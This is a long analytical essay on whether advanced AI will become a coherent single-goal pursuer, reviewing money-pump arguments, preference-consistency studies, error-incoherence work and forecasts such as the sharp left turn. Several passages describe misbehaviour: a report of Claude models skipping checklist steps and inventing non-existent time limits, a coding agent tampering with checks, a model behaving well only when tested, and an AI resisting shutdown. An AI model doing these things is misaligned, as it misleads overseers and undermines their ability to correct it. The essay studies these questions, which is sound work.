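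AI models may also be easier to exploit than people. The programs that learned to beat the Go program KataGo could practise against a copy that never adapted. Anyone negotiating with a widely used AI model could likewise question it thousands of times to find a weakness, then use the same trick on every copy. Andrews cites a 2025 finding that money pumps can exploit language models' inconsistent preferences. Bales's objection is therefore convincing for rare and private decisions, but weaker for an AI that buys and sells all day.

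### The cost of being consistent

An agent has to find its inconsistencies before it can remove them. If it describes its options by 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possible options and 576 million billion pairs of them. At a billion pairs a second, the agent would need about 18 years to compare them all. With 40 features, it would need about 19 million years.

Beliefs raise the same difficulty. Andrews describes an efficient test for whether someone could construct a guaranteed loss from a set of stated probabilities. But the computation required depends on the number of possible states of the world, and 30 logically unrelated events can combine in about a billion ways. Making sure that an agent will be consistent in every situation it could meet is much harder than checking a short list of stated beliefs or past purchases.

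An agent can easily be consistent by scoring every option with one fixed formula and choosing the highest score. A chess program that only counts pieces ranks positions consistently, but it plays badly. It is harder to find a score that is consistent and also accounts for everything that matters. An agent that uses different heuristics for different kinds of decision may choose better overall, even though its choices are sometimes inconsistent.

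A limited agent should therefore repair an inconsistency only if the repair is worth the cost. Let n be the number of decisions it still has to make, q the chance that any one of them exposes the inconsistency, L the average loss when that happens, and C the cost of the repair. The repair is worthwhile if

n × q × L > C.

Suppose an inconsistency loses an agent three cents once in every thousand decisions, and repairing it costs $10,000. The agent would have to make more than 333 million decisions before the repair saved more than it cost. No person makes that many decisions of one kind, but a popular AI model might. Wide use therefore strengthens the case for removing common inconsistencies, though rare ones may never be worth repairing.

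Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems. He adds that people probably won't notice failures that are too hard for a powerful AI to fix, so the AI may still look consistent to us. That is plausible for many kinds of decision, but it assumes that a weaker mind can't find a stronger one's mistakes. KataGo lost to programs that were weak at ordinary Go. They exploited its misjudgement of positions rather than a cycle of preferences, but inconsistent preferences aren't obviously harder to find.

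### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose an agent does maximise expected utility. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argues that this alone tells us nothing about how it will behave. Take any agent at all, and let h be everything that has happened so far. Now define a utility function

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

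We can define an agent's utility function so that it gets one unit of utility at every step for doing what it actually does, and less for doing anything else. (If the agent could extend its life by acting differently, we can set its utility to zero from the first departure onwards.) Under this definition, even a robot that lies on the floor and twitches is a perfect maximiser. The diner who paid three cents may have wanted that exact series of swaps. A model whose choice of treatment depends on the wording may have a utility function that favours treatments described with survival rates.

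People often do care about sequences of events, though appealing to this can look like a trick. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to visit Paris and come back, so the airline hasn't pumped them for money.

The shopping test rules out some behaviour only because it treats an apple on Monday and an apple on Tuesday as the same thing. If the shopper wanted apples on Monday in particular, the purchases may have been sensible. We can't predict anything from consistency until we know which differences between outcomes matter to the agent. Andrews accepts a related limit, that an agent can pass every test of consistency while pursuing a terrible objective.

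Yudkowsky has replied to Shah that training would remove such strange preferences. If training grades an AI on later results, strategies that run in circles will get low grades, so an AI that loves circular trades for their own sake won't emerge. This is a good reason to expect AI systems trained this way to care about results, but it depends on how people train AI, not on the mathematics of consistent choice. In his post, Shah objects only to inferring goals from intelligence alone, and treats whether people will build goal-directed AI as a separate question.

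An agent with a single utility function can still have several goals in the ordinary sense. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a version of Omohundro's argument, describes a chess program whose owners also want it to play checkers. The program must assign a value to winning each game. If a win is worth 3 at chess and 2 at checkers, the program has one utility function and two goals. Someone who cares about family, work and music, and always makes the same trade-offs among them, is just as coherent as an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

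An agent might not need to make the same trade-offs in every context. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* considers an agent that values dogs and diamonds. It could learn not to waste resources that would get it more of either, without adopting one utility function for every context. Whether this works depends on which resources the contexts share. A person who pays $20 to save an hour at work, but won't pay $5 to save an hour at home, is wasting time or money if both payments come from the same budget. If the employer pays at work and the money can't be spent on anything else, there may be no waste.

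### Which goal would repair reach?

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but argues that incoherence still creates pressure for change. On this view, coherence depends on whether the agent's behaviour fits the preferences it actually has. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the arguing couple will probably settle the matter and drive off.

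In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership provided. Perhaps this outcome was exactly the program's goal. But if its aims are to save money and get a good membership, and it weighs them differently at each step, the program and its developers both have a reason to change how it decides. A rival program that doesn't make the mistake may also replace it.

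This is a good answer to the claim that coherence has no practical consequences. But Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Grace also doubts whether a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent, since the diner preferred each new slice to the last.

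If repair happens, Grace expects the agent to end up close to where it began, with less internal conflict. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. Grace also expects a repaired agent to pursue its aims more forcefully, since it no longer works against itself.

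The pizza example shows how much this leaves open. The diner can break the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal gives a different favourite:

| Preference the diner reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Mushroom over onion | Onion, pineapple, mushroom |
| Onion over pineapple | Pineapple, mushroom, onion |
| Pineapple over mushroom | Mushroom, onion, pineapple |

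All three orders are equally consistent. Which one the diner settles on might depend on which preference is weakest, or on which swap first makes the diner notice the problem. Similarly, two AI systems with identical inconsistencies could repair them differently and end up with different goals. An AI that starts with many human-like values would most naturally end up with many human-like values and steadier trade-offs among them. To reach one simple goal, it would have to discard most of what it cared about, and avoiding waste gives it no reason to do that.

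### What the coherence argument does establish

The argument supports the claim that if an agent cares about results, its inconsistencies regularly waste something it values, and it or its developers can easily find and fix them, its choices in those situations will tend to become more consistent.

If this limited version of the argument is right, forecasters should see inconsistencies fade first in frequent decisions where mistakes cause measurable losses, such as purchasing, and last longer in decisions that are rare or have hard-to-compare options. If an AI became more capable but the inconsistencies that are common and cause large losses did not decline, that would be evidence against even this limited version.

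The claim doesn't imply that quirks in general will disappear, because a quirk can be consistent. Grace imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. This preference contradicts nothing else the creature wants, so the creature has no internal reason to change. But if an AI with this quirk buys a red ball for $15 because it is Tuesday, and its owner wouldn't pay $13, the owner has a good reason to correct it. The pressure to change then comes from the owner's preferences, and it works only if the owner notices the quirk and can still change the AI.

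## How consistent current models are in their preferences, errors and long tasks

If inconsistency makes an agent less able to achieve its goals, or costs its owner money, models should become more consistent as they improve. Researchers have started to measure whether this happens, but they use "coherence" for three different properties.

An AI system that books business travel can be coherent in three ways. Its choices are coherent if one utility function could describe how it ranks flights and hotels. Its errors are coherent if, having booked the wrong airport once, it would book the same wrong airport whenever someone reran the request. It is coherent over time if it can spend hours arranging a twelve-city tour without losing track of what the client wanted. A system can have any of these properties without the others. For example, one that successfully arranges every tour might still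 choose between two equally good hotels by which comes first on the list.

### A utility function for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently 23 language models choose between outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely the model was to choose each outcome over another.

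They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce these probabilities. No model answers with perfect consistency, so their method treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with an average μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[ (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ],

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, using the normal curve. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a free lunch has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The bottom of the fraction is 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts all the averages and standard deviations until they match the model's answers as closely as possible. If even the best match is poor, the answers don't reflect a single ranking.

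The match improved steadily with the models' general ability, and circular preferences became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model answering at random. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions too, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

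This is good evidence that capable models answer such questions from something like a stable ranking. However, the method can make a model look more consistent than it is. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time once the researchers averaged over both orders, so it would appear indifferent. The larger models were more decisive even after this averaging, so the problem is probably smaller for them.

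A consistent ranking can also contain human quirks. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum later, GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which also describes people's choices well. On such a curve, a sum's value falls steeply over the first few months and more slowly after that. For example, someone who divides the value of a payment n months away by 1 + 0.3n would take $1,000 today over $1,200 in a month, which is worth only $923 to them now. But they would choose $1,200 in 13 months over $1,000 in 12, since those are worth $245 and $217 to them now. A year later, they would prefer the $1,000. Someone who discounted by the same percentage every month would never reverse their preference like this.

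The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues compared later sums only with money available immediately, so they observed no preference reversals. But their results suggest that a model's choices can become easier to describe with a utility function while at least one human quirk gets stronger.

### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

An agent that pursues a goal should put effort into bringing about the outcome it says it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in June with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini.

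They first used the same method to fit utilities for outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and government policies. The fitted rankings predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and at least 0.889 for every combination of model and subject. So the earlier finding held up in newer models.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without being told which version each came from.

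Across 8,400 pairs, the entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable improvement for any model on any of the four tasks, a total of 28 combinations.

Zhou and Ackerman showed that the models could do better, and that the judges could recognise better work, by adding a plain appeal for effort to some prompts. The resulting entries won 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. They won partly because they were longer and used rarer words, which the judges tended to favour, but they also had better arguments and more fluent translations. Entries also won 61.2% of the time when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled".

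Disbelief in the story can't fully explain why models ignored the sponsor, because they did respond to some sponsors. When the prize would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman deliberately picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so this looks more like a general aversion to helping with harm than the pursuit of a personal ranking.

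The rankings may still matter when a model makes a choice rather than performs a task. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Similarly, a translator may have firm views about charities and translate equally well for all of them. That is sensible in a professional, but a pure goal-pursuer would not behave this way if its goal were its top-ranked outcome.

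### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A utility function that fits 500 outcomes might not extend to new ones. In another June study, *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made graded versions of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. They put each original outcome on a seven-step ladder, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A ladder about receiving a generator, for instance, could run from a very poor generator to an excellent one. After several checks that the steps were in the right order, they kept 100 ladders.

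Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, asking about each pair 20 times. If a model prefers a decent generator to some other outcome, it should prefer an excellent generator at least as strongly. The rate at which it chooses the ladder's outcome should therefore never fall from one step to the next step up, a property they call strict monotonicity. With 100 ladders and 30 comparisons, each model produced 3,000 sequences of seven rates, and its score was the share of sequences that never fell.

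The average score across 16 model settings was 59.5%. Scores ranged from 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining, to 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. A model could therefore pick the excellent generator over the decent one, but pick the excellent one less often than the decent one when each was compared with something else.

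The scores make the choices look less consistent than they were, because a sequence fails if the rate falls at any of its six upward steps, even by one answer out of 20. If falls were independent and equally likely at every step, a score of 59.5% would mean that the rate did not fall at about 92% of steps. The choices did rise overall on most ladders, and a ladder's step helped predict choices the researchers had held back.

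A model can also pass the test without responding to the ladder at all, because a sequence that stays at 100% or at 0% from bottom to top never falls. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and unusually flat sequences, with a reliable upward trend in only 58% of them. The pretrained GLM-4.5 had such a trend in 87% but came last. A flat sequence may be reasonable if the other outcome is much better or much worse than everything on the ladder, but it means the scores measure a mixture of consistency and firmness.

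This matters for the question of scale. Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement in larger models, as the three sizes of GPT-5.4 show:

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

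Three sizes of one model are weak evidence about scale in general, especially because companies often train their small models to imitate larger ones. The results show that a model can avoid cycles among fixed outcomes and still fail the harder test of keeping every ladder in order, so they are compatible with the finding that circular preferences become rarer in more capable models.

Reasoning raised the score in five of the six models, and by a lot in GPT-5.4. But in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, it also reduced the share of sequences with a reliable upward trend, so some of the gain may have come from firmer answers rather than better-ordered values.

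### Testing the axioms with investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the standard economic axioms more directly. In July they reported results for 12 models, which chose between investments with different expected returns and standard deviations. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. For the open models, the researchers read the probability of each letter directly from the network, and for most of the others they estimated it by asking repeatedly. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six requirements:

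| Requirement | What a consistent model does | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Chooses equally often between two identical investments | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a higher return with lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one investment gradually improves | 1.000 for all |
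| Transitivity | Has no circular preferences | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two investments when a clearly worse third one appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models easily passed the tests that matter most to an investor. They never favoured an investment that was worse in both respects, and they seldom preferred one investment to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But Buchanan and Foster had averaged out the effect of the options' order before running those tests. The reflexivity scores show that this effect was strong, with several models almost always picking the same letter when the two investments were identical. This is harmless when the investments are identical, but the order could also decide a choice between two that a model finds nearly equal.

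The low scores for independence need care too. The score is

2 / (1 + r),

where r is the factor by which the odds between the two original investments change. If a model favours A over B by 3 to 1, and by 9 to 1 after the useless third option appears, r is 3 and the score is 0.5. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of about fifteenfold. But a change from 15,000 to 1 down to 1,000 to 1 would hardly ever alter the decision. Gemma 4 also had the strongest preferences of all the models, and Llama 3.1 8B, which had the weakest, got the best score. So a low score may partly reflect how decisive a model is. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, which would affect decisions mainly when the options are close.

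All 12 models disliked risk, but by different amounts. Buchanan and Foster described each model's preferences by the formula

V = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected return in per cent, R is μ² plus the squared standard deviation, and β measures the dislike of risk. Suppose one investment returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30, and another returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10. A model prefers the first if β is below about 0.0057. Qwen3 8B, at 0.0031, would take it, while Ministral 3, at 0.0114, would choose the safer one. Both models are fairly consistent, and they disagree. The researchers could also move Llama 3.1 8B close to a chosen level of risk aversion with further training.

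### Do models repeat their mistakes?

The tests so far concern choices with no right answer. On questions that have one, researchers can ask whether a model keeps making the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the division of error into squared bias and variance that explained why crude rules can beat flexible ones. Instead of retraining a model on different data, they gave one trained model the same question many times, usually at least 30. They defined error incoherence as

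error incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance).

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model answers 108, 110, 112 and 110. Its average is 110, so its squared bias is 100. The variance of its answers is 2, so its error incoherence is 2/102, or about 0.02. Another model answers 90, 110, 95 and 105. Its average is 100, so its squared bias is 0. The variance of its answers is 62.5, so its error incoherence is 1. By this measure, the second model's errors are entirely incoherent, even though its average squared error is smaller.

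The researchers wanted to know how advanced AI is likely to fail. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would keep producing the same bad outcome, so its errors would be mostly bias. A "hot mess", a system that does not act consistently towards any goal, would make errors that were mostly variance, and its failures would look more like industrial accidents.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included difficult science questions, repairs to real software, and multiple-choice questions such as whether the model would want to avoid being shut down. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed, so an agent that failed the same checks every time had a high bias.

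On every task, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

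A model may reason for longer because it is uncertain which of several options to choose, so long reasoning may accompany erratic answers without causing them. Another of the researchers' results supports this. When they allowed the models more reasoning, errors became slightly less incoherent in every model except Sonnet 4.

Averaging several attempts had a clearer effect. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same. An agent can use this when it writes a plan or answers a question, but not when it takes an irreversible action such as sending an email, so variance is harder to remove from those actions.

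### Are larger models more of a mess?

Hägele and colleagues were testing an idea that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had proposed in 2023. He had asked a small group of researchers to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Entities ranked higher for intelligence were generally ranked lower for coherence. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and people may find an intelligent creature's behaviour incoherent just because it has more goals than a simple creature, or goals that are harder to recognise.

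The experiments on AI models had mixed results. As Qwen3 got larger, its errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they stayed as incoherent or became more so, though the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so more of the remaining error was incoherent.

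*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, first objects to measuring incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one in a million would be almost perfect, but it would count as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error would be variance. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM sees no reason to feel safe from a powerful AI just because it scores as incoherent.

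This objection is correct, and it applies to less extreme cases. Suppose an old model has an error of 40, of which 20 is bias and 20 is variance, and a new one has an error of 10, of which 2 is bias and 8 is variance. Error incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%, but the new model is more reliable, with less bias and less variance. A commenter on the post added that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, so they may play the same position differently in two games without making a mistake.

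RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments on scale, larger models' errors were equally or less incoherent. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, error incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. RobertM dismisses the artificial task as evidence about misaligned goals, arguing that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. The critique seems fair for language models. The results don't support a general rule that larger models make less consistent errors, though they don't support the opposite rule for hard questions either.

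One of the paper's authors replied that the team agreed with some of the criticism. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for their measure and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. After the team's revisions, *The Hot Mess of AI* and its conference abstract use "error incoherence" instead of "incoherence". In the accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between error incoherence and intelligence as "inconsistent" and call the link with longer tasks the most robust finding. But the revised abstract still contains the prediction that future AI is more likely to cause accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

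That prediction depends on cases the experiments left out. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They say that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. For instance, a coding agent that has learned to pass checks by tampering with them might do so on every run. RobertM also suggests that an AI might behave well during tests and pursue its own goal afterwards. Its later misbehaviour might be very consistent, but we couldn't learn that from the errors it made during testing.

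Another commenter defended the basic idea, arguing that a model with a powerful general ability to reach goals should fail consistently if training gave it the wrong goal, because it would know how to achieve that goal. Erratic failures are therefore some evidence that a model isn't like this. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is weak as long as most of the errors come from questions that are too hard for the model. A chess player who wants to win will also make erratic mistakes when guessing in positions beyond their ability.

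We should also expect consistency to take work. Hägele and colleagues point out that almost none of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to pursuing one fixed goal. RobertM replies in a post, using a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none amount to writing grammatical English either, yet training produces models that write it. Companies are working hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods, and their progress is easier to measure.

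### Tasks that take a person days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this progress by a model's time horizon. Its researchers give models a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task much faster.

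In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would grow tenfold in a year.

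The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the variation in how fast people work could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

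Work inside companies may also be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were extrapolated from another index of ability, which may explain some of the gap. But it is plausible that models can't keep going for as long on real work, because it has unclear aims and depends on other people.

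Even on METR's own tasks, the growth in time horizons shows that models have become much more persistent. This persistence is a kind of goal pursuit. To finish a task that takes a person several days, a model has to remember what it is trying to do, notice when something has gone wrong and return to the plan after dealing with it.

They could have done so without acquiring any lasting goal. Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of finishing a task of T hours is then

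0.5^(T/H),

where H is its time horizon. With a horizon of one hour, it fails in half of all one-hour tasks. With a horizon of 27 hours, it fails in about 2.5% of them. Making fewer mistakes, or catching more of them, is therefore enough to lengthen the horizon. The formula also shows how quickly a demand for reliability shortens it. The model with a 27-hour horizon could manage only about 9 hours with 80% reliability, and about 23 minutes with 99%. Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly, so these figures are only illustrations.

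Longer time horizons are also compatible with the results on error incoherence, which depends on whether a model's failures resemble each other. A time horizon depends on how often the model fails, so models can complete far longer tasks than before and still fail in a different way each time.

In METR's tests, the goal comes from the instructions. A model will speed up a program in one run and look for a bug in a different program in the next, if researchers ask it to. Similarly, a person who finishes long projects for many clients is persistent, but we wouldn't conclude that all the projects served a single private aim.

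Persistence also depends on the kind of task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When a task has an automatic check, a model can find its mistakes and try again, so some of its apparent persistence may come from the check. If so, models should stray from the goal sooner on tasks that give no feedback on mistakes.

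To find evidence of a single goal, researchers would have to compare a model's behaviour across tasks. They could give it many unrelated long assignments that each leave it some freedom, and check whether it uses that freedom to bring about the same kind of outcome every time. Zhou and Ackerman's competition is a small version of this test, with short tasks and a prize stated in the prompt. A model that puts little extra effort into a single essay for its favourite outcome might behave differently over several days of work, when it has many more chances to steer the result.

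## Forecasts: will advanced AI become a pure goal-pursuer?

Current AI models can finish long tasks, but researchers have found little sign of a private aim that carries over from one task to the next. Some forecasters expect more capable AI to become a pure goal-pursuer, an agent with one stable goal, and they think that goal will probably be one nobody intended.

### Four claims in one forecast

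This forecast makes four claims, which people often accept or reject together:

- AI will lose its human-like quirks.
- It will lose heuristics of every kind.
- One goal will come to control everything it does.
- That goal will differ from the one its developers intended.

None of these claims implies the next. A model can lose a human quirk and have a different one instead, like the models that reacted to framing in the opposite direction from people. An AI without heuristics might still have no goal of its own, like a route planner that checks every road and finds a route to wherever its user asks. And an AI that pursues a single goal might be pursuing the right one.

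Later claims can also be true when earlier ones are false. One goal could take over an AI while its heuristics remain. A chess engine, for example, pursues only winning, but does so with a network full of learned judgements. An AI with many motives, rather than one goal, could still have some very harmful ones.

If someone gives each of the four claims a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, they should give the whole forecast only a 24% chance. That is a reason to doubt the whole forecast, but it is little help in judging the danger, because an AI might cause a disaster without fitting the forecast.

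### What could replace an AI's heuristics

Further training mostly replaces heuristics that lower the model's score, as probably happened with the errors on trick puzzles. But the score can be a poor guide. Yudkowsky points out in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that human raters make predictable mistakes. A model that learned perfectly from their ratings would therefore learn to exploit those mistakes.

Training may also fail to find a better method because it changes a network in small steps and mostly keeps those that help immediately. Someone who types quickly with two fingers would eventually be faster with ten, but slower for the first few weeks. A person can accept that delay to become faster later, but a training process that keeps only immediate improvements would stay with the two-finger method.

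Explicit planning and tools can reduce a model's reliance on heuristics without changing the network. A model that runs code to add two numbers no longer needs its mental arithmetic. Developers have most reason to encourage this when mistakes are serious or the task is unfamiliar. But, as in chess, a model still needs quick judgements to guide its planning.

A model's habits can also interfere with a procedure that is supposed to control them. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research describes an example in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026. Anthropic's Claude models often stopped work early on large projects, so Greenblatt made them go through a checklist before finishing. They skipped steps and made up excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist. Instructions and separate AI reviewers tailored to the problem fixed about 80% of one part of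 it and about 50% of another.

An AI that could revise itself or design its successor might get further. Unlike the training process, it could accept a temporary loss to reach a better method, and it could look for flaws that no test had measured. A commenter on *Biased AI heuistics* suggested that an AI starting with human heuristics might quickly modify itself to remove them.

An AI that could revise itself would choose what to change based on what it already wanted. Nate Soares of MIRI makes this point about people in *A central AI alignment problem*. Clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but they don't want to give up enjoying good food and eat only when they calculate that it will leave them more descendants, even though natural selection shaped their appetites by that standard. A self-revising AI might likewise correct its misjudgements of probability and keep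 most of its motives.

An AI that tried to turn itself into a pure goal-pursuer would need to understand its own heuristics, which may be as obscure to it as ours are to us. If it trained a new network instead, it would have the same trouble human developers have in controlling what the network learned. Someone would also have to judge whether the successor was an improvement. Greenblatt found that current models do their worst work on open-ended questions like this, which can't be checked automatically.

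### The sharp left turn

Soares uses the comparison with evolution to argue more broadly that people's abilities worked in new conditions, while the link between their desires and reproduction weakened. For most of human history, people's appetites led them to do things that tended to leave more descendants. When people became able to reason about almost anything, they invented contraception instead of pursuing descendants for their own sake.

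Soares expects something similar to happen to AI, and calls it a "sharp left turn". Developers might train a system in many simulated environments until it follows instructions, lets people shut it down and answers moral questions well. Later the system starts to perform well in areas far outside its training, such as physics or psychology. Its good behaviour then turns out to have been shallow, and it begins to resist shutdown. He doesn't think this requires an AI that improves itself, since people overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

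The argument depends on a difference between capabilities and values. Like Yudkowsky, Soares expects training to push very different systems towards similar abilities, but not towards the goals that developers want. He describes the goal as a "free parameter", meaning that it could be almost anything without making the system less capable.

Learned skills may not be fully separable from goals. A good nurse's skill includes noticing when a patient is uncomfortable, and a nurse who stopped caring about patients might notice less. Similarly, if an AI's abilities consist partly of habits learned from a particular kind of work, they may include some of that work's aims. Soares's argument is strongest for a system with a separate planner that works equally well for any goal.

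The human example also supports only part of the forecast. People ended up caring about things other than reproduction, which shows that training can produce unintended values. But they care about food, friends, music and much else, and nothing in their history suggests that one goal took over. Soares himself says that people are powerful without being very "lawful", meaning that their thinking is far from ideally consistent.

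Soares's prediction is hard to test in advance. He reasonably does not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because a system can know what people value without sharing their values. But he also says that most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He allows that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

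*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. One reason is that recognising a good outcome is often easier than achieving it. Most people know that a cure for dementia would be good, though nobody can yet produce one. An AI that had learned to care about patients might keep caring about them as its medical skills improved.

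The review attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI. As long as people can observe and correct a system, they can extend its values to new situations as they arise. A system that acts alone for long periods has to rely on the values it already has. The review is mostly pessimistic.

### Values as a collection of heuristics

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a different account of what training produces. They describe human values as "shards", which CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When a friend smiles at something you said, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led you to say it. After many such events, you tend to seek out friends and amuse them, which is part of what it means to value friendship.

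A shard can be more than a simple reflex. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* gives Turner and Pope's example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby first learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and then to keep track of where it might be. The desire for juice comes to include some knowledge of the world and some planning. Different shards push a person towards different plans, so what the person does depends on which shards are active and how strong they are.

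Developers also train AI by reinforcement, so AI systems might acquire values in the same way. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, asks whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The theory plausibly extends from people to AI, but this is uncertain because a language model first learns to predict text, which is unlike anything a baby does, and developers often reward it for things like passing automatic checks rather than for friendship.

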